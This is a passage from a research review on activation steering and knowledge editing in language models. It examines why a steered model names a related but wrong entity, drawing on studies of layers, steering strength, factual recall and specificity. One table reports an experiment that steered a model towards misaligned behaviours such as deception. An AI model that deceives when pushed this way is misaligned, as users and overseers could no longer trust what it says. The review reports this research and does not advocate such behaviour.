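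Other studies vary the edited layers but measure different effects. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) takes a finished MEMIT edit and applies the change at one layer alone, or at every layer except one. No single layer was sufficient or necessary for the effect on how models weigh evidence. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that editing a chosen layer and its neighbours gave better overall editing performance than editing the chosen layer alone.

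Restricting an edit to a few layers could also suppress its spread to related facts that should change. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), ordinary edits change only the shallower layers, but models use deeper layers for the later steps of a multi-step question. It proposes a second round of edits to those deeper layers. Adding layers indiscriminately seems to help little, though. In *ACE* (2025), most editing methods improved only marginally on multi-step questions when they edited many more layers.

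None of these comparisons varies only the number of layers while holding the edit's success constant and applying the harder tests. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* makes such an experiment possible by separating how an editor calculates a change from how it distributes that change across layers. A researcher can therefore spread ROME over several layers or confine MEMIT to one, scale each version until its edits carry over equally well to reworded prompts, and then ask relation and distracted neighbourhood questions to find out whether editing more layers itself causes spillover.

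## Steering towards particular people, places and claims

Steering with a vector for a particular person or place may produce that person or place, or only something of the same type. The MIT answer that Chang and Yasin reported would be an example of producing only the type. Several experiments have steered models towards named people, landmarks and cities, and they failed in different ways.

### Impersonating public figures

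Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits such as extraversion to impersonations of Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking. They built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 only, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored how well the responses showed the behaviour. The table compares steering with prompts such as "You are" followed by a description of the persona.

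| Category | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For some identities, including Marie Curie and a doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points below prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model speaks but can't supply the knowledge needed to be a particular person. A "Marie Curie vector" might give the model a scientist's manner without bringing up her discoveries. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it. The pirate persona also did much worse under steering, though playing a pirate takes a distinctive vocabulary more than biographical facts. The prompt also has the advantage of containing Curie's name, which the model can use at every layer, while the vector enters only at layer 15.

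The failures could have been near misses, vague imitations or broken text, and broken text was clearly part of the problem. Across all behaviours, steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted responses. Responses for public figures also deteriorated early as the steering strength increased. Bas and Novak interpret the failures as vague imitation, but they published no sample responses that would let a reader check this.

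Bas and Novak did not count near misses. The judge scored each response against a description of the intended figure, so a response in the voice of Einstein instead of Curie would have scored low. A judge asked to guess which person each response imitated could have identified these near misses. Bas and Novak also never varied the number of layers, and they acknowledge that trying more layers might improve the categories that steered badly.

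### The Eiffel Tower at many layers

A landmark is an easier target because the model only has to mention it. In May 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do the same with the Eiffel Tower.

Both projects steered with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. People interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

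Sparse autoencoders were available for only seven of Llama's 32 layers, from layer 3 to layer 27, and Louapre found Eiffel Tower features in all seven. There were 19, including six at layer 3 and two at layer 27. Louapre started with the one clear feature at layer 15 because of the common view that middle layers represent abstract concepts, while early features respond to particular input words and late ones prepare particular output words. The experiment did not compare layer 15 with other single layers.

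Louapre discarded features that seemed to represent Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general. This was possible because the dictionary had separate directions for the Eiffel Tower and for these related concepts. Chang and Yasin's vectors did not separate related concepts, since they averaged everything in a text about the right answer.

But according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it steers, and its influence on the output is a better one. The tokens that Louapre's layer-15 feature most directly promotes include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which have no obvious connection with the tower. The feature's effect on the model's answers presumably depends on what later layers do with it.

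### Mentioning the tower and still making sense

Only a narrow range of steering coefficients was useful. In Louapre's tests on 50 prompts, coefficients below 5 did almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more but wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced repetitive strings such as "E E E E E". The best coefficient was 8.5, a little over half the typical length of an activation at layer 15.

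The right strength also depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 made it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When asked for business ideas, the model clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11, while 8 had no obvious effect beyond a possible hint of French food and culture.

That hint is the closest the experiment comes to a near miss. It suggests that weak steering may lead the model to mention the tower's general surroundings before the tower itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that words outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than words inside it, which would allow this. But the evidence is a single answer that Louapre judged by eye.

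In a larger test with 400 prompts, a judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on three measures. With a steering coefficient of 8.5, the average scores were 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of each response's three scores, which is zero if any score is zero, averaged 0.44. Instructing the model to mention the tower in every response, instead of steering it, raised that average to 1.67.

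If every response had scored exactly the averages of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, the combined score, which is a harmonic mean, would have been about 1.0. The actual score was less than half that, so many responses must have done well on one measure and badly on another. Some mentioned the tower in poor text, and others were sensible but left it out.

Louapre did not count related but wrong entities. The judge sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure, which Louapre considered too strict. Some of these responses may have referred indirectly to the Eiffel Tower and others may have reached only the general subject, but they all count as failures in the score.

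### What more features added

Louapre next clamped the feature at layer 15, setting it to a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount to it. This increased references to the tower without harming the other scores. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words then made the text more fluent.

The final experiment compared steering one feature with steering two (at layers 15 and 19) and eight (spread over layers 11, 15, 19 and 23). An automated search set a separate strength for each feature. The combined score improved only marginally. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, while references to the tower became slightly weaker.

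This experiment directly compares steering one layer with steering several, but it never steered every layer, and it changed the number of features along with the number of layers. The search could have set the strength of any extra feature to zero, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as the single feature. Louapre considers two possible explanations for the small gain. The features may have much the same effect, as the overlap between the texts that activate them suggests, or the search may have missed a better combination because the scores were so noisy. The experiment gives no sign that steering more layers shifted the model from the tower to its neighbours, but the scoring would probably have missed such a shift.

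### Wrong names that are not neighbours

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked at which wrong names a steered model gives. They told a model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In the steered trials, they added a vector for one of 821 concepts, made by subtracting activations on neutral prompts from activations on prompts about the concept. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, and steered many layers, one at a time.

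Qwen often detected the intervention without naming the concept. It reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent responses at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in only 13.9% at the best layer for identification. Without steering, it never reported an injected thought.

Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple" and another 6.0% were "dog". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models were falling back on default words. When asked to "Name a word", an unsteered Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, although the question about injected thoughts didn't make "apple" likely without steering.

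*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar gap in models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3% of them exactly. It reported 9% of random vectors, so the concept vectors had a distinctive effect even when the model couldn't name the concept.

A steering vector that fails to produce its target therefore doesn't necessarily produce a related entity. But when the question asks for a university, the model's default answer will probably be a famous one, which will look like a near miss. MIT could have been such a default answer.

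One could check this by steering the same question with a vector for an unrelated concept. If the model still output MIT, that would be its default answer, and the closeness to Harvard would be a coincidence. The case for a near miss would be much stronger if MIT appeared only with the Harvard vector.

### Reaching the right word

Steering can make a model name a particular place when the contrast is well chosen. Billa made a vector from 20 prompts whose answer was Paris and 20 whose answer was London. Both are European capitals, so the subtraction should remove much of what they share. When steered at a suitable layer, OLMo-2-1B completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris". It also placed the British government in Paris and added that the French government was there too. The few published examples all name Paris rather than a related city such as Lyon or Brussels, but Billa steered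 only one layer at a time and did not count near misses.

Billa explains this success by converting the vector into token scores, as the model does with its final activations. Steering should work when the intended token ranks near the top. In Gemma-2-2B, the intended token ranked first for several pairs of opposites, such as solid and liquid. It ranked third for a set of geography questions where the target was "Spanish". The two tokens above it could be variants of the same word or neighbours such as other languages. Listing a vector's top tokens before steering would take little compute and could show which related but wrong words the model is likely to produce, at least at late layers, where few later steps can change the result.

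The same explanation implies a weakness in steering, because a vector that promotes the word "Paris" will promote it whatever the question is. A model that names Paris as the capital of England shows no understanding of geography. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows how easily this effect can be mistaken for a real repair.

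Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). The model almost always answered "entailment", even when asked whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". They built a vector from the difference between 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses to contradictions, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Every correct response ended in "contradiction" and every incorrect one in "entailment", so the vector included the difference between those two words.

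Yuan and Vlachos count an intervention as specific if it fixes the failing questions without damaging related ones that the model already gets right. The related questions must have the same set of possible answers. A trivia test wouldn't reveal a bias towards the word "contradiction", for example, because that word isn't a plausible answer to trivia questions. Their test, Cross-Rule Transfer, used 500 questions where the right answer was "entailment". Steering cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of the questions.

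Gating had hidden the damage. When the researchers applied the vector only to question types whose answer was "contradiction", the model answered all of those questions correctly and its other answers didn't change. This kind of gating requires knowing the question type in advance, and here the type determines the answer.

Further checks suggested that the vector only changed the final word. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" worked as well as steering. Steering only the final answer token kept the full benefit, while steering only the reasoning before it gave no benefit.

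A vector for a fact could fail in the same way, making a model name Harvard for El Anatsui's honorary doctorate and also for everyone else's. To detect this, an experimenter would need the equivalent of neighbourhood questions, which here would be questions about degrees from other universities that the unsteered model answers correctly.

### The fall between strengths 1.0 and 1.5

Yuan and Vlachos also varied the strength of ungated steering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on their own dataset and on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships.

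| Strength | Own dataset | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3 | 50.0 |

Accuracy is perfect up to a strength of 1.0 and then falls sharply. Yuan and Vlachos explain that at 1.5 the vector overshoots and turns entailments into contradictions. The overall score is still 68.3%, close to the 69.6% without steering, because the strongly steered model correctly identifies the contradictions that the unsteered model missed but misses many of the entailments.

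The paper's discussion of the same sweep contradicts these figures. It says that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to fix the failing questions and that strengths of 1.0 or more damage the others, so no setting is safe. Elsewhere, the paper describes the perfect scores as applying only to contradictions. But the starting score of 69.6% matches the model's accuracy on the full mixture of questions, whereas its accuracy on contradictions alone was zero.

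The discrepancy matters because the Cross-Rule Transfer test used a strength of 1.5, just above the point where the fall occurs. If the table covers both kinds of question, weaker steering was specific and the damage came from steering too strongly. If it covers only contradictions, steering may have harmed the entailments at every useful strength. Repeating Cross-Rule Transfer at 0.25 would show which explanation is right.

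In these experiments, Yuan and Vlachos steered only one layer at a time. As a control, they steered layer 2 instead, which raised accuracy by only 15.4 points and caused 3,465 side effects. Each of their questions has two possible answers, so the model had no opportunity to name a related but wrong entity.

### A distracting name in the prompt

A vector can also seem specific on some prompts but not on others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the one being steered, and robust specificity means it still does so in unfamiliar or misleading conditions.

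They applied these definitions to faithfulness hallucinations, in which a model ignores a supplied passage and answers from memory. One of their questions is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The real answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but an altered passage names Duke, and steering should make the model answer Duke. The model should still answer Arkansas if there is no passage, or if the passage gives only the 1996 winner, Kentucky.

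Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods in four models. They searched for the best layer and token position and steered only there. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers before and after steering with difference-in-means vectors. The training examples for these vectors included questions without a passage, to help preserve the model's memory.

| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
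|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering made the models' answers more faithful to the altered passages and barely changed their answers when they were given no passage. With a distracting passage, accuracy fell sharply in every model, and the other four steering methods gave similar results. The vectors seem to have strengthened a general tendency to take answers from the passage, whether or not it answered the question.

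Kentucky would be a near miss in this example, since it is another college team that won the same championship. Many of the new errors may be near misses, because Goyal and Daumé wrote the distracting passages on the same topic as the question. But they checked only whether each answer exactly matched the right one. Sorting the wrong answers into names copied from the passage, other related names and everything else would show how many near misses steering caused, and how many of them came from the prompt instead of the model's memory.

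## How models recall facts, and how a push can select the wrong neighbour

A steered model answers "MIT" when "MIT" gets a higher score than "Harvard". Knowing how a model computes those scores without steering helps explain how a push meant to produce "Harvard" could cause this.

### Three stages of recall

Much of the later research starts from an account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the stages are:

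1. Early layers add information about the subject, Beats Music, at the last token of its name.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts the answer, "Apple", from the subject's representation.

To find the order of these stages, they stopped the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few adjacent layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%.

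To test the first stage, the researchers converted the subject's activation into token scores and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Removing the output of ten early feed-forward networks reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

For the third stage, the researchers converted the output of each attention module into token scores. The model's final answer ranked first in these scores at one or more layers for 68.2% of the prompts. In the subject's representation, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token.

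The subject's representation can also contain related but wrong entities. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is only one published example, but it shows that such entities can enter the computation well before the model produces an answer.

Later tests support the stages but not every detail. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models. Early feed-forward networks mattered most in the GPT and Llama models, as in the original account, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their evidence for Qwen is mixed, because restoring early attention outputs had a large effect but severing them had little. They attribute the small effect to a severing method that was too weak.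 The best layers for steering recall may therefore differ between model families.

### Answers as sums

The second account, from February 2024, concerns how the model combines this information. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each part of Pythia-2.8B directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

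- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country" and raise many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward networks at the last token raise many countries without favouring the right one.

Most of these contributions can't produce the answer alone. The model chooses "Italy" because it fits both the subject and the relation, so all four raise its score. The subject heads also act when their information is irrelevant. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

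This explains why wrong answers of the right type rank highly even when the model is correct. The relation raises the scores of other countries too, and they lack only the boost from the subject. But Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers. Models raised the scores of all the right answers and lowered the scores of those they had already given, so the sum includes negative contributions. Their feed-forward networks also used information about the subject to raise the answers' scores, whereas in Pythia the feed-forward contribution hardly depended on the subject.

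### Facts that a model has learned but can't retrieve

A model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. Every training sentence had the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the countries they tested, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly.

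A second copy of the model was first trained on other facts in five formats, then given the same training on these capitals. It completed the list format correctly for 97.7% of the countries, although neither stage of training had used that format. Both copies had learned the capitals about equally well but differed in whether they could retrieve them.

Jang and colleagues then replaced the first copy's activation at the last token of "- Capital of X:", which they call the context state. The table shows the share of capitals that the model generated exactly when they replaced it at layer 4.

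| Where the replacement came from | Exact recall |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.000 |
| "The capital of X is", same country | 0.963 |
| "The capital of X is", different country | 0.951 |
| A question about a currency | 0.946 |
| A question about a population | 0.928 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.734 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.000 |

An activation from a question about another country made the model retrieve the capital of the country in the prompt, not the other country's capital. The context state therefore acts more like a request than an answer. This fits the staged account, in which the last token must carry a suitable request before later layers can extract anything from the subject.

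Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect at any of the seven layers tested, presumably because the information there was already good enough. The intervention also worked in reverse, since putting the list format's context state into "The capital of X is" reduced recall from 0.997 to 0.023.

Jang and colleagues built a single direction by subtracting the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is", so it contained nothing about capitals. Adding it at one layer raised recall in the list format from 0.000 to 0.921. A direction built from birth-year facts worked almost as well on capitals, at 0.910, and one built from capitals worked almost as well on birth years.

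The direction isn't always the only route to recall. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts without the added direction and 99.3% with it, but a broader vector worked nearly as well (94.4%) even after the researchers removed the direction from it. The experiments used small models and short, invented facts, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that the context state explains every failure of recall.

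Even so, they show that a push at one layer and one token can bring out the right fact without containing any information about it. Nothing in such a push favours Harvard's neighbours. Chang and Yasin's push was very different, because it came from activations averaged over a text about the answer.

### Two failures at different depths

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B failed at two stages when answering factual questions in languages other than English. They used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers. When the model succeeded, the English answer usually emerged first, ranking highest at around layer 21, and the answer in the question's language overtook it in the last few layers.

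The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, it formed the right English answer but failed to translate it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. Lu and colleagues traced some of these failures to the second stage of recall. At layer 16, the word for the relation ranked first at the last token in 43.3% of English prompts, but in only 32.7% of non-English prompts.

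They made a different vector for each failure:

- The translation vector is the average activation on translation prompts minus the average on recall prompts. Added at layer 21, it raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted successfully from 39.6% to 67.7%.
- The recall vector is the average activation on prompts that include five worked examples. Added at layer 3, at double strength, it helped the model form the right English answer.

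Together, the vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, though putting the five examples in the prompt worked better. The study covers only one model, but it gives a clear reason to steer different layers differently, since the two failures needed different vectors at opposite ends of the network.

### How a push for Harvard can select MIT

Suppose an unsteered model answering the El Anatsui question gives London a score of 5.0, MIT 4.2 and Harvard 3.9. A push adds 2.0 to the scores of both American universities, and a small extra amount to Harvard's alone. All these numbers are invented. The percentages in the table are the resulting probabilities if the model has only these three options.

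| Push | London | MIT | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 (56%) | 4.2 (25%) | 3.9 (19%) |
| 2.0 to both, 0.2 more to Harvard | 5.0 (14%) | 6.2 (45%) | 6.1 (41%) |
| 2.0 to both, 0.5 more to Harvard | 5.0 (12%) | 6.2 (40%) | 6.4 (48%) |

With the extra 0.2, the push raises Harvard more than any other answer, but the model still outputs MIT. Harvard began 0.3 behind MIT, and only the extra 0.2 narrows that gap, because the shared 2.0 raises both answers equally.

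The answer also depends on the strength of the push. If we multiply the whole push in the middle row by t, MIT overtakes London when t passes 0.4, and Harvard overtakes MIT when t passes 1.5, so the near miss occurs between those two strengths. With the more specific push in the bottom row, it occurs only between 0.4 and 0.6. If the extra amount for Harvard were 0.75 or more, MIT would never win.

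In this example, a near miss means the push was too weak or not specific enough. But real scores don't keep rising in straight lines. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that most words' probabilities rise and then fall as steering gets stronger.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied the same kind of contest in real models, without steering them towards a topic first. They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on factual questions from PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity. In many failures, the researchers could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, but another token ranked first at the end.

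They then edited the final activation, raising the right token's support to the median level in the model's own successes. In most of the models, this put the right token first in the majority of failures. In most of the remaining cases, the original rival stayed ahead. One difficulty is that raising one token also moves others. If w_H and w_M are the vectors that convert the final activation into scores for Harvard and MIT, a push of size d in Harvard's direction changes the gap between them by

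d × (|w_H| − |w_M| cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, nine-tenths of the push goes to both and only a tenth of it separates them.

This edit often corrected the first token, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A steering method that promotes only the start of a name may therefore get the rest of the name wrong.

### A push towards the type of answer

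The model may have answered MIT because the push favoured a kind of answer rather than Harvard itself. The additive account makes this plausible, because models have many components that raise the scores of all answers of one type. Chang and Yasin's push also kept the features that Harvard and MIT share.

To explain the example, the push must have favoured a narrower type than "university", such as famous American universities. A push towards universities in general would have raised London as much as MIT, so London would have stayed ahead.

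An experimenter could check this by rebuilding the push with Yale or Stanford as the intended answer. If the model still outputs MIT, the push is selecting the type of answer, and MIT is the model's most likely answer of that type. The push should then also raise the scores of all American universities by about the same amount.

### Overlap between similar entities

Alternatively, the push may have been aimed at Harvard but raised MIT's score too, because the model represents the two so similarly. In that case, other words' scores should rise in proportion to how similar the words are to Harvard. MIT's score should rise more than Stanford's, and the score for "Boston" might also rise, though it isn't a university.

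Some evidence links crowded representations to errors. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 near neighbours, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) compared topics within one language at a time. Models recalled facts less accurately on topics whose representations interfered more with those for English.

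Neither result shows that the wrong answers were the neighbours. Crowded questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as obscure subjects. The perfect score for the least crowded group suggests that those questions were unusual.

In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. By the final layer, associations with Elon Musk, a more famous technology entrepreneur, dominate, and the model gives Musk's name a much higher probability than Ganor's. The error looks like overlap, but the men's shared first name or Musk's fame could explain it instead.

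A better test would first check whether the model can recall the relevant facts about both entities. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) does this for pairs of similar scientists, such as the biochemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold, by asking about each one separately and then asking a question that only one of them fits. If a model can recall the relevant facts about both and still names the wrong one, missing knowledge can't be the reason. Running the same check before steering would identify questions on which a near miss is more likely to reflect confusion between two entities.

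### Too strong a push

Steering too strongly is a less convincing explanation for a fluent answer like Chang and Yasin's, because it usually produces filler or broken text. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), researchers strengthened selected attention heads in Pythia-6.9B by a factor of 10. The model then gave the factual answer less than 70% of the time, and most of its other responses began with "the" or "also".

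The strength needed to restore a fact can be close to the strength that damages the text. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, gave models a prompt containing a false answer and steered them to recall the true one. In Gemma-2-2B, a coefficient of 30 at layer 6 raised accuracy on PopQA from near zero to 66%, but it worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output much less fluent. Steering in the other direction, from recall to copying, took a coefficient of only 3 and worked at more positions. With a coefficient of 100, the text collapsed when steering in either direction.

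Steering at a range of strengths would show whether the push was too strong or too weak. If weaker steering produces Harvard and stronger steering produces MIT, the push was probably too strong. If the order is reversed, as in the worked example, the push was too weak.

### A fact the model never stored

If Gemma had never stored the answer, its own recall would not add to the push towards Harvard. If that push were slightly too weak, the model's general tendency to name some universities over others would determine its answer.

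Unsteered models often show such preferences. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of the entities in wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and 20% to 40% appeared more often with the entity in the question than the right ones did. A model might name a better-known director, or the film's producer, instead of the film's real director. These errors would count as near misses if they appeared after steering. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction linked to word frequency, the right answer rarely recovered, so frequency alone probably doesn't decide the answer.

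A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. In an extreme case reported in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

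These figures are weak evidence about a model as small as Gemma-2-2B. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with Ruscio and Thompson's paper, reports a test that suits small models. The test gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the other three, which had a billion parameters or fewer.

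The first token also gives a hint, so a model could guess the rest of the answer. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues compared right starts with wrong starts of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This is good evidence of stored knowledge across many questions, but weak evidence about any single question. It might be even weaker for Harvard, because the first token could be the whole name.

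Steering could also test whether the model has stored the fact. An experimenter could measure how strong a push it takes to make the model say Harvard, then do the same for Yale with the same kind of push. If the model has stored the fact, the true answer should generally take a weaker push, after adjusting for how likely each name was before steering. If true and false answers take equally strong pushes across many questions, the model is probably repeating what the vector contains.

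### What finer control over layers could fix

Separate strengths for different layers could help most when the push mixes general and specific information in different proportions at different depths. Suppose, in the worked example, that the early layers supply the 2.0 that both universities share and the late layers supply the extra 0.2 for Harvard. Doubling the strength of the late layers alone gives Harvard 6.3 and MIT 6.2, which puts Harvard ahead. With one strength for every layer, the whole push would have to grow by more than half to do the same, which might garble the text. For Chang and Yasin's explanation to hold, segmented steering would have to be strengthening the specific information separately, as in this example.

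If the proportions are the same at every layer, separate strengths offer no such advantage. The vector itself has to change, for example by subtracting the activations of a matched text about MIT. Lu and colleagues' result also depended on using different vectors at different layers, which segmented steering does not do.

Finer control could reduce overlap if some layers separate Harvard from MIT better than others. An experimenter could measure the similarity of the two universities' steering vectors at every layer and push only at layers where the similarity is low. But this wouldn't remove any overlap between the vectors that convert the final activation into scores, because the effect of every push passes through that step.

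If the push is too strong, lowering it at every layer may be enough. Adjusting layers separately is worth the extra settings only if some layers need a strong push and others work badly with one.

A model can't recall a fact it never stored, whichever layers are steered. Steering can still make it say the right name, but the information then has to come from the vector. Li and colleagues did this at a single layer with a change optimised for one answer. For such facts, a more precise vector would therefore probably help more than finer control over which layers to steer.
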